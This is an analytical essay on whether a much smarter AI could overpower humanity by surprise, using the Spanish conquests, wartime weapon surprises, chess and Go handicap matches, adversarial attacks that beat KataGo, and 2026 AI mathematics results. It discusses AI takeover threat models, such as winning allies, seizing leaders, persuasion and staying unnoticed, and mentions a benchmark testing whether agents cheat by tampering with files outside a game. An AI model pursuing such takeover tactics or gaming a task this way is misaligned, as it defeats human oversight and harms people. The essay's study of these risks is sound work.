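The kidnappings were a different kind of surprise, the unpredicted move described earlier. The Incas do not seem to have thought that Pizarro would dare to seize their emperor, but an Inca general who learned of the plan the night before would have understood it at once and kept the emperor away.

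Disease comes much closer to magic. Commenting on the AI Impacts essay, Matthew Barnett drew on books by Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann to argue that Old World diseases were the main reason for these conquests and that technology and strategy mattered little. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and it set off the civil war by killing the emperor Huayna Capac and his successor. One estimate Barnett quotes is that it killed 60–90% of the population within a few years. He adds that Europeans could not conquer African states until the late 19th century, although many of those states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans were already immune to the diseases Europeans carried.

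Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. The order of events in Mexico partly supports both views. Cortés took the emperor hostage before smallpox appears in Kokotajlo's account, so disease does not explain his first success. But he then lost the city and retook it only after the epidemic. In Peru the disease came first, and it is hard to imagine 168 men doing as well against a united empire.

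However much disease contributed to the Spanish conquests, it is poor evidence about clever opponents. Nobody in 1520 understood infection, so the Spaniards could not have planned the epidemics that helped them. An opponent who did understand infection could cause epidemics on purpose. That is a good reason to worry, but the conquests are not an example of it.

Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army at the final assault, and the rest were allies. One could fairly describe the siege as a revolt by the empire's neighbours and subjects with a Spanish contingent. Kokotajlo credits Spanish diplomacy, which he attributes to experience, since Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken Mexico. The allies had an understandable reason to fight, since they resented Aztec rule, but they did not foresee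 that the Spaniards would later break their treaties and rule over them too.

Accounts of what the defenders were thinking are unreliable because so much of the evidence comes from the winners. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers made the native population seem exotic and childlike to justify the conquest. Stories of bewildered natives served that purpose well.

The Incas also learned how to fight the Spaniards. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But by then the Spaniards held the capital and had Inca allies. Manco could not retake the city, and his followers drifted away. Even so, the Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

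Kokotajlo's third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, is a useful test because little about him was new to his enemies. Between 1506 and 1513, he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his opponents had more cannon than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better, and he found local allies. He sought ports rather than whole empires, but his case still supports Kokotajlo's conclusion that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take a great deal very quickly. Like Karnofsky's argument about defeat by familiar means, this conclusion does not depend on magic.

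### Surprise between industrial armies

A single new weapon and the response to it are easier to follow in modern wars than in the conquests, where too many causes are tangled together. *On Flexibility* (2011), by the Israeli officer Meir Finkel, examines how armies recover from such surprises. Finkel borrows the scholar Efraim Kam's distinction between not knowing about an innovation, such as the Japanese torpedo at Pearl Harbor, and knowing about it but misjudging its effect. Deception can add to either problem. Finkel cites the intelligence scholar Michael Handel, who separated hiding the strength you have, as the Soviet Union did before 1941, from displaying strength you lack, as Hitler and Mussolini did in the 1930s.

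Neither of Kam's categories is quite magic, since an army can be unaware of a torpedo and still know all the physics that makes it run. One case from the Second World War comes close. Williamson Murray's *Military Adaptation in War* (2009) describes how German scientists came to believe that radar would not work at wavelengths of a few centimetres. In November 1942 the head of the Telefunken laboratories said that little could be achieved there, and "only at great cost". Several weeks later the Germans captured a British set that gave navigators a radar picture of the ground, and were astonished to find that it used centimetre waves. An expert who had seen the British plan that autumn might well have said it would fail, which is what Arbital means by strong uncontainability. One captured set was enough to correct the mistake, but German devices that could detect this radar's transmissions,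 and in some cases home in on them, did not begin to appear until the winter of 1943–44, roughly a year later.

The foil that British bombers dropped over Hamburg in July 1943 was a very different surprise, because both sides had already thought of it. A strip of aluminium cut to the right length returns a radar echo like an aircraft's, so a cloud of strips looks like an enormous fleet. Britain held the foil back for 18 months for fear that Germany would copy it. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Germans had considered the same idea and abandoned it out of a similar fear. But they had no countermeasure ready, and their ground and night-fighter radars used the same wavelength, so strips of a single length jammed them all. Britain lost only 12 of 791 aircraft on the first night, according to HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched*. The second British raid, three nights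 later, started a firestorm. The official death toll was 41,800.

The protection faded quickly. Murray gives loss rates of 1.5%, 2.2%, 3.5% and 4% for the four British raids on Hamburg, the last of them in early August. By the middle of that month the Germans were using two new tactics. Day fighters hunted over the target by the light of searchlights and fires, and night fighters flew inside the stream of bombers. On 17 August the Germans shot down 40 of the 597 bombers that attacked the research station at Peenemünde, or 6.7%. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, gives losses of 7.6% and 6.3% for raids on Berlin on 31 August and 3 September. The British commander, Arthur Harris, then suspended attacks on the city. Berlin was farther away and better defended than Hamburg, so these rates overstate the German recovery somewhat. The Germans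 were also lucky. They had been about to abandon a new airborne radar because it could not detect targets at close range, but it happened to use a longer wavelength that the foil did not block.

That same summer the Germans produced a far less sophisticated surprise of their own. They mounted upward-firing cannon in their night fighters and attacked British bombers from underneath, in their blind spot. Crews rarely realised what was happening in time to escape. A few reported it, but the officers who debriefed them refused to believe that fighters were shooting upwards. Many airmen who watched bombers explode thought they were seeing special shells fired to frighten them. British intelligence still did not know about the tactic that winter, although anyone could have understood an upward-pointing gun from a pencil sketch.

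### The war of October 1973

Egypt's anti-tank missiles belong to Kam's other category, because the Israelis knew about the Soviet-made Sagger but misjudged what it would do in Egyptian hands. Israel had won in 1967 with fast tanks and aircraft, but the opening of the 1973 war "shattered Israeli assumptions" about both, according to *Crossing under Fire*. Egypt crossed the Suez Canal and held its gains on the far side.

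Israel responded mostly by changing its tactics. American anti-tank missiles arrived too late for the main fighting. Analysts at the CIA (1975) concluded that the Israelis had relearned that "no single weapon can long dominate the battlefield" and that tanks needed other arms fighting beside them. The Modern War Institute's *Penetrate Disintegrate and Exploit* (2024) describes an Israeli counteroffensive in the second week of the war that crossed the canal, broke up the air defences and reduced the anti-tank systems. On 17 October the Israelis caught an Egyptian armoured brigade on the move and destroyed all 60 of its tanks within 15 minutes.

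Aircraft had a harder technical problem: Israel had spent years developing electronic countermeasures against two older Soviet anti-aircraft missiles but had none against the newer SA-6. Israel Defense's *On Flexibility*, a review of Finkel's book, reports that the air force first changed its method of attack and then, with help from industry, had worked out the missile's guidance system by the end of the war, which lasted less than three weeks.

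New weapons were only part of Israel's trouble that month. On the Golan Heights, about 177 Israeli tanks faced more than 1,400 Syrian armoured vehicles, and most of Israel's reserves were still at home. The Syrians attacked with massed tanks and hardly any infantry. This was neither new nor especially skilful, but they still came close to breaking through in the south. The Israelis would have been in serious danger there even if the anti-tank missile had not existed.

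At sea, Israel had had more time to adapt. In October 1967 Egyptian boats fired four Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer Elath, hit it three times and sank it. The Israeli navy decided that large ships had no chance against such boats and built small, fast ones. Their crews learned to detect the enemy's search radar, turn bow-on to an approaching missile to present a smaller target, and fire rockets that spread radar-reflecting chaff across its path. In 1973 Arab boats fired about 50 missiles and scored no hits. The new tactics were only part of the reason, because the Arab crews also left their radars on, fired from maximum range and then ran for harbour.

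### How long adaptation took

| Surprise | What the defender had missed | Time to an effective answer |
|---|---|---|
| Centimetre radar, winter 1942–43 | That it could work | Weeks to understand, about a year to exploit |
| Foil over Hamburg, July 1943 | Little, but no remedy was ready | About three weeks |
| Upward-firing guns, summer 1943 | That the enemy was using them | Several months at least |
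| Anti-tank missiles, October 1973 | How much damage they would do | One to two weeks |
| Styx missile, October 1967 | How vulnerable a large ship was | Up to six years, until the next test in battle |

These times are rough, and what counts as "effective" is a judgement, but stranger weapons did not consistently take longer to counter. The upward-firing gun was the simplest weapon on the list, yet it went unanswered for months because few of its victims came home to describe it. The foil was obvious to everyone on the first night, which made it easier to counter. An attacker who wanted to keep an advantage would therefore care at least as much about going unnoticed as about being hard to understand.

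Adaptation also has to come before the war is over. Albert Speer, who ran German arms production, told Hitler that six more raids like the firestorm would bring arms production to a halt. Those raids did not come, partly because the defences recovered and partly because Hamburg had been an unusually good target, near a river mouth that showed up clearly on radar and attacked in warm, dry weather. The Egyptian air force had no time to adapt in 1967, because Israel destroyed it in the opening hours of the war. Finkel counts that attack as a surprising use of a known weapon, the bomber.

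Finkel's own collection of cases supports the same conclusion. Marcus (2014), reviewing Finkel's *On Flexibility*, counts seven. Finkel grades recovery on a scale from striking back with a counter, through neutralising the damage and limiting it, to failing to limit it. Four cases are recoveries: the German responses to the Soviet T-34 tank and to the foil, and the two Israeli ones of 1973. The three failures are the slow British reaction to German armour, the French collapse in 1940 and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. None of these failures was caused by a weapon that the losers could not understand. Finkel blames inflexible organisations, and in Afghanistan the surprise was largely the Soviet army's own ineffectiveness. Finkel presumably chose cases that would show the value of flexibility, so we cannot infer from the ratio of four to three how often armies recover.

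### The cat and the emus

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski considered the opposite case, in which the smarter side fails. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however well he modelled its mind. Einstein could have tried force, but his intelligence would not have helped, and the cat might have resisted him quite well. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns on trucks set out to massacre emus that were troubling farmers. The birds scattered, and the army lost what people now call the Emu War.

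Cegłowski is right that intelligence achieves nothing without some means of acting. He had in mind an AI on a server that would have to persuade people to do things for it, which would put it in something like Hawking's position. But his cat and emu examples are weaker than they look. People routinely take cats to the vet in carriers designed for the purpose. The Australians were dealing with a farm pest, and they could very likely have killed far more emus if their survival had depended on it.

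The larger difference is that a cat or an emu does not plan. You can't win over an emu by promising to help it against its neighbours, or frighten it with a forged letter. Cortés could make promises to the people he met, which is how a landing party of 500 became part of an army of at least 80,000. A mind skilled at persuasion has many more ways to influence opponents who understand language and have ambitions of their own, so it may find a cat harder to influence than the cat's owner.

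The emus survived without understanding machine guns because there were many of them, spread over a wide area, and no single attack could kill them all. By contrast, the Inca empire depended on one emperor, who could be kidnapped, and German air defence relied on one wavelength, which could be jammed. Spreading out protects defenders against some attacks that nobody has thought of, provided that the attacker cannot reach everything at once.

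### How far these cases apply to a superintelligence

The wars above were all fought between humans, so they probably make adaptation look easier than it would be against a superintelligence. German engineers could learn from a captured British radar, and copy what was useful, because they were as able as the people who built it. Humans who captured a superintelligence's device might take much longer to work out what it did. But the attackers in the modern cases already had factories, air forces and navies. An AI without these would have to acquire them before it could surprise anyone on this scale, and people might notice the attempt.

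The famous cases are also a biased sample, because less is written about new weapons that failed on their first day or expeditions that conquered nothing. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but he predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a similar story from about the same time, and went looking for one. That is better than picking three favourites, but he was looking for a success, and he does not count the failures, saying only that he believes there were few. Finkel cites a broader sample, an analysis by Ronald Sherwin and Barton Whaley of 93 strategic attacks between 1914 and 1973. They found that attackers who used deception were very likely to achieve surprise, and that many others achieved it without deception. This is good evidence that surprise is common in war, but it does not show how often the surprise came from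 a fact the defender did not know.

Finkel, writing in the journal PRISM, expects most battlefield uses of AI, such as drone swarms, to produce the same kinds of surprise as earlier weapons, and he recommends the same remedy. He says armies should assume that they will have to invent the last 30% of their doctrine in the field, and should practise being surprised. The Israeli army runs a wartime learning centre that collects reports from its units and sends solutions back within 24 hours, which is very fast by the standards of the table above. Such a centre would not have saved the Egyptian air force in 1967, and it still depends on someone surviving to make a report and someone else believing it.

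## Chess, checkers and Go: known rules, unknown best play

In war it is often hard to tell whether the losers lacked a fact about the world, failed to work out what the known facts allowed, or were weaker. Board games rule out the first explanation because both players know every rule. When one wins in a way nobody foresaw, the surprise must come from consequences of the rules that the other had not worked out.

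Chess also has a good measure of skill, the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. Players gain points when they do better than their rating predicts and lose points when they do worse. If your opponent's rating is *d* points higher than yours, your expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. Someone facing an opponent rated 400 points higher expects 1/11, or about 9%.

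The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* lists the chess engine Stockfish at 3700 and the human record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. With a gap of 818 points, the Elo formula gives Carlsen at his peak an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), or about 0.9%. Over 100 games he would score about one point, most likely from two draws. This estimate is rough, because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, and humans play too few serious games against Stockfish to test the formula across so large a gap.

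### How much room there was above the best humans

In checkers, the best human play left hardly any room for improvement. In 2007, after almost two decades of computing, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues published a proof that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had lost only a handful of serious games in about 40 years, so even a superintelligence would have drawn nearly every game against him.

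In the 1920s the world chess champion José Raúl Capablanca worried that the leading players were becoming so good that all their games would end in draws, and he proposed a larger board. Today's engines are rated about 800 points above the best human ever. They may be close to perfect play, since most games between top engines are draws. Some players suspect that the engines could already draw against a perfect opponent, but nobody has proved this. Computers have worked out perfect play only for positions with seven or fewer pieces, and those include many wins that nobody can explain. Draws between engines are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two engines with the same blind spot would never exploit it against each other.

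In Go, the weaker player can take a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the game. Professionals could therefore express how far they were from perfect play as the number of stones they would need against God. In *Code Name*, a forum thread that xela (2026) started, two players recall such guesses without giving a source. One remembers professionals saying, before AlphaGo, that they would always win with three stones, or perhaps four. According to the other, Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the 20th century, said that the result would be uncertain with two stones, but that he would be quite sure of winning with three and could bet his life on it with four.

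If the quotations are accurate, the guesses were rather good. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and won their three-game match 2–1. He lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move and won the last by 11.5 points, according to *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

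The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reports that two stones are worth about 17 points and that Shin's aim in the second game was simply to keep that lead. He deliberately opened with a long, well-known sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less open space in which to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, though at one stage in the middle of the game he thought he was losing. Critics of the magic argument would give a defender roughly the same advice, which is to stay in positions that people already understand.

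The match probably makes humans look a little stronger than they are. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin received extra time as well as handicap stones, to make the chances roughly equal. He had five hours plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin had also spent years studying with AI, which Go Seigen never did, and KataGo does not play perfectly.

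Other professionals did worse in faster games. In April 2026 seven Korean professionals each played one game against a different AI, in a public test announced in PR Newswire's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026). They had five minutes each plus a few short extensions. By xela's tally, they lost the only three-stone game on time, won the only four-stone game, won one of the three five-stone games, and won both six-stone games. Seven games are too few to establish how many stones a professional needs, but two seems about right for the best player in the world with plenty of time, while an ordinary professional in a fast game probably needs at least four.

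### Move 37

Before AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, most Go players expected humans to stay ahead of computers for some time. Older programs had beaten top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation.

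In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players had long believed that such a move so early in the game gave the opponent too much secure territory along the side. Professional commentators wondered at first whether it was a mistake. DeepMind said AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and lost the game.

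Experts did not predict Move 37, and at least for a while after it was played, they did not see why it was good, even though they knew every rule of the game. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) used AlphaGo's play as a small-scale example of strong uncontainability. Professionals who analysed the first two games had thought that Lee was doing well and that the game later turned against him. Yudkowsky suggested that Lee might have been falling steadily behind from the start, through small mistakes that no human could see. He also granted that Go contains less "sheer, qualitative magic" than the real world, because people know all of Go's laws.

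So the consequences of known rules are enough to produce something like the air conditioner, which supports the looser reading of strong uncontainability. But the effect is milder in Go, because anyone can count the territory and see who won once the game has gone on long enough, and professionals have since copied many such moves from programs.

Yudkowsky had also mocked the commentators: "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported that Lee then won the fourth game, after AlphaGo played a series of strange moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky added a note that the loss partly invalidated his essay, and concluded that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that many of its moves looked stupid because they were too clever for humans to understand, but a few were real mistakes.

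A defender has trouble telling such an opponent's brilliant moves from its mistakes. According to the Chinese report on Shin's match, when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, professionals today assume it has already found a good continuation, so they avoid fighting. This is usually wise, but it lets a program with a strong reputation get away with some real mistakes.

### The belief that there is nothing left to learn

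Yudkowsky argues against the idea that the best humans are near the ceiling in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes that chess consists of a limited number of ideas, such as attacking two pieces at once, and that everyone who has learned them belongs to the same "top tier". When an International Master named Assi visits, Humman puts his own chances against Assi at 40%. International Master is the title one below grandmaster and usually means a rating of about 2400. Tessa, a young woman, looks up the rating Humman would need and finds that it is 2330. This matches the rating formula, in which a 70-point deficit gives an expected score of 40%.

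Humman loses, puts it down to luck, and offers to team up with Assi so they can cover each other's weaknesses. He later reasons about AI in the same way. He argues that humans have reached the top tier of intelligence because they have language and abstract thought, so nothing could be truly smarter. At the end, two mosquito-sized robots land on Humman's and Tessa's necks and kill them while they are still arguing.

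Humman says he cannot imagine a better player because such a person would need a "miracle move that I didn't know was possible", and the rules of chess allow no miracles. He confuses knowing the rules with knowing their consequences. Humman knows that every move Assi makes is legal, but Assi is better because he has a sense of how the board will look five or fifteen moves later. Humman lacks that sense, so he does not notice that he is losing until his last rook is gone.

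Several readers complained in the comments that Humman is a caricature. Another replied that people at Google DeepMind had seriously made one of his arguments, that a superior partner always gains by trading with an inferior one. Even if few people hold Humman's view in full, the story refutes a common inference, from "I can't see how anyone could do this better" to "nobody could". Capablanca, who knew far more about chess than Humman, made a version of it.

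But we cannot infer from the story how much room there is above the best humans in any particular domain. Checkers had almost none above Tinsley, chess had a great deal above Carlsen, and Go had at least a couple of stones above Shin. A much more skilled side can also lose if it starts with weaker forces.

### What extra pieces can buy

One way to measure this is material odds, a handicap in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. An amateur rated about 1100 tried it against Stockfish 14, rated around 3550. In an even game, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million. The amateur won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without both bishops.

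Rook odds were much harder. The amateur lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before the first win. At knight odds, the amateur lost every game.

The winning method was to avoid disasters and exchange pieces at every opportunity. A queen is usually counted as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so the amateur began a queen-odds game with 39 points against Stockfish's 30. After both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the score was 27 against 18. The lead was still nine points, but it had grown from 30% to 50% of Stockfish's remaining material, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with.

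This shows that the rules of chess limit what skill can achieve. A player with only a king, however intelligent, cannot checkmate anyone. Similarly, a large enough advantage in weapons, money and people might protect humanity from a much smarter opponent. But it is hard to know how large an advantage is enough, and chess players have recently been surprised by the answer in their own game.

Stockfish is not designed for odds games. It chooses the moves that work best against good replies, which is a poor way to trick a beginner when it is a queen down. Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs them on his home computers, explained one difference in a forum thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The side with less material should avoid even exchanges, the opposite of the amateur's method,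 because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an early success at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a later test at rook odds, with prize money for wins and draws. For decades, chess players had assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. In the latest challenge, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the engine gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight.

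| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time for each player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
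| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, among the best blitz players | Mostly 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Many titled players tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but only Xiong finished with a winning score. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with an International Master when giving rook odds, and with a strong grandmaster, rated around 2600, when giving knight odds. In fast games at full queen odds, a human needs to be close to International Master strength to break even, so the 1100-rated amateur who easily beat Stockfish would very likely lose.

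The value of a queen had therefore fallen a great deal within a few years, although the rules had not changed. The amateur was right that some handicap always suffices. But the estimated size depends on which opponent you test, and one that has practised playing from behind may need far less material to win than one that has not. People estimating how large an advantage they would need over a rogue AI have no such opponent to test.

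The results also show that time and skill help a defender. Leela moved at blitz speed throughout, but its performance at rook odds was about 600 rating points lower against players with 90 minutes than against players with three. A knight is worth perhaps 600 points between a player rated 2400 and one rated 1800, but almost nothing between eight-year-olds, who soon blunder away a piece anyway. Even strong players had to use the extra material very well. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as scored by Stockfish, and some people lost with more than 90%.

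### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

Elo ratings work because skill is mostly transitive, meaning that if Ann usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Carol, Ann will probably beat Carol. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an exception. They trained a program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats every human in an even game.

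KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could not look at the weights of KataGo's network, but the adversary could feed it any position and use its responses to plan ahead. The adversary began by playing random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo, then faced stronger versions as it started winning.

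The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose each move from its neural network's output without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this tactic with a simple rule about passing and trained another adversary.

In Go, you capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could have saved the ring at many points but does not. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

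The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo, even though KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. When it examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

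For KataGo, this attack is much like magic, because the winning plan is visible on the board but KataGo does not evaluate it as a threat. Yet the attacker is far weaker at Go in general. The attack depends on a gap in the defender's understanding, and finding such a gap does not require a clever opponent. An automated search found this one. People testing Go programs had already noticed that the networks had trouble with ring-shaped groups, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this to win.

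KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The extra training made KataGo safe against the original adversary, but a newly trained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. Another new adversary used a different trick against a slightly older version, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions then forbids it to recapture.

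In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds. The last adversary still won 42% of games against the final version of KataGo at the same high level of search. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, in case the old type caused the weakness. The transformer version lost 78% of games to a new version of the ring attack.

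Those results, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, cover KataGo only up to May 2024, and newer versions may be harder to beat. KataGo gained support for transformers in 2026, but the third experiment suggests that this alone will not remove the flaw. Shin does not seem to have used the ring trick in his match.

The defences made attacks less reliable. One new adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race version of KataGo when KataGo searched little, but only 4% when it searched more. Tseng and colleagues also found that training KataGo against any fixed attack takes little computation, so they think training it against enough different attacks might produce a complete defence. This partly supports the thesis of diminishing returns. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on a ring of stones that a person can teach a novice to handle in minutes. KataGo had trained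 on thousands of examples without learning the general idea, which shows that a defender can have extensive experience of a threat without understanding it.

Whether humans could beat a superintelligence this way depends partly on their access to it. The researchers had a copy of their opponent that they knew would not learn between games, and they could practise against it as often as they liked. A company that holds an AI's weights has similar access and should use it to look for weaknesses. The company loses most of this advantage once the AI is running elsewhere and changing itself.

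Chess engines have blind spots too. The LessWrong post on Stockfish shows a position in which White's extra pieces are useless because Black can safely move the king back and forth behind a blocked wall of pawns. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the 50-move rule forces a draw, and Leela does no better.

In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that chess programs were well past the "superhuman with bugs" stage and that no human could see a flaw in their play with the naked eye. This was too strong, at least for unusual positions. But Stockfish hardly ever loses a game because of the flaw. A commenter on the post explains that Stockfish's developers accept only changes that improve its results in games against itself, and that detecting such positions has not been worth the added complexity. The post concludes that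 an AI could have weaknesses that any child can see and still defeat us, which seems right. A weakness helps the weaker side only if that side can bring about the situations that expose it. The ring attack does this in Go, but hardly anyone manages it against Stockfish.

### When players can leave the board

All these results assume that the players stay within the game. Carlsen's 0.9%, for example, assumes that he cannot unplug the computer. AI agents may also have options outside the game, and *CheatBench* (2026) tests whether they use them. In one of its tasks, an agent starts from a favourable position in chess or Go and has to beat Stockfish or KataGo, which the instructions describe as another AI agent. The agent can also open files, send requests to other software and reset the game up to six times. A rating based on its moves would not measure what it could do with the files.

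The rules of chess also fix each side's resources. Leela can replace its missing rook only by promoting a pawn, and it cannot persuade Xiong's pieces to change sides. Cortés did something close to that in Mexico. Games at material odds therefore probably understate what a persuasive opponent could do from a poor start. But a missing rook does not stop Leela from thinking, whereas an AI that loses its electricity or servers cannot think at all.

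Chess also gives the weaker player advantages that a real conflict might not. A fast player has to wait for a slow one to move. Players can also lose many games while they learn how the opponent plays, but humanity might have only one attempt against a superintelligence. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the challenge, and the amateur needed about 50 attempts to beat Stockfish at rook odds.

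The weaker side might need only a draw, however. At rook odds, the Jerusalem players won five of their 31 games but avoided defeat in 13. Players in the later challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually accepted a repetition of moves while it was far behind. A stalemate with a rogue AI could also be good enough for people, provided the AI did not use the time to gain more resources.

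## Mathematics and cryptography in 2026: which expert beliefs failed

In mathematics, as in a board game, all the rules are known. Mathematicians settled on the standard axioms about a century ago, and their theorems follow from those axioms. They also often say what they believe is true long before anyone can prove it. In 2026 AI systems settled many of these open questions within a few months, so we can check how well deep understanding protected the experts from surprise.

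The largest batch of results came on the night of 6 October, when the AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. None of the results made progress on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

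### Three beliefs about hard problems

The beliefs that failed most clearly were about how fast a computer can solve certain problems. Computer scientists describe an algorithm's speed by how the number of steps grows with the input size, *n*, usually ignoring constant factors.

The 3SUM problem is to find out whether a list of *n* whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A clever method takes about *n*^2 steps. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points. The standard method takes about *n*^3 steps, and a similar hypothesis ruled out any exponent below 3.

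The third belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any setting meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2^*n* steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, that minimum would double with every ten extra variables.

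Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, believed all three conjectures. After the refutations, he published his reasons, which he had written down about two years earlier, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He believed the 3SUM conjecture because many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and because it was his opinion. He wished he had something like the Cook-Levin theorem, which shows that a fast algorithm for logic puzzles of this kind would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. P = NP is hard to believe because so much would follow from it, whereas a faster 3SUM algorithm would speed up only 15 to 20 known equivalent problems.

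Other experts reasoned similarly, with varying confidence. Vassilevska Williams's lecture slides, *A Fine-Grained Approach to Algorithms and Complexity*, stressed that many important problems had seen "No improvements in many decades!" In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version of ETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. The abstract of *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* (Institute for Advanced Study) said more neutrally that ETH would have many consequences whether true or false.

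The computer scientists' confidence rested mostly on a long record of failed attempts, whereas a chemist who is confident that no reagent turns lead into gold has a theory of why it cannot happen.

### How much faster the new algorithms are

An Anthropic model lowered the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992 and the exponent for shortest paths with whole-number distances to 2.9995. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, whose slides had stressed the decades without improvement, wrote up the proof. The hypotheses that these exponents could not fall below 2 and 3 are therefore false, but the gains are tiny.

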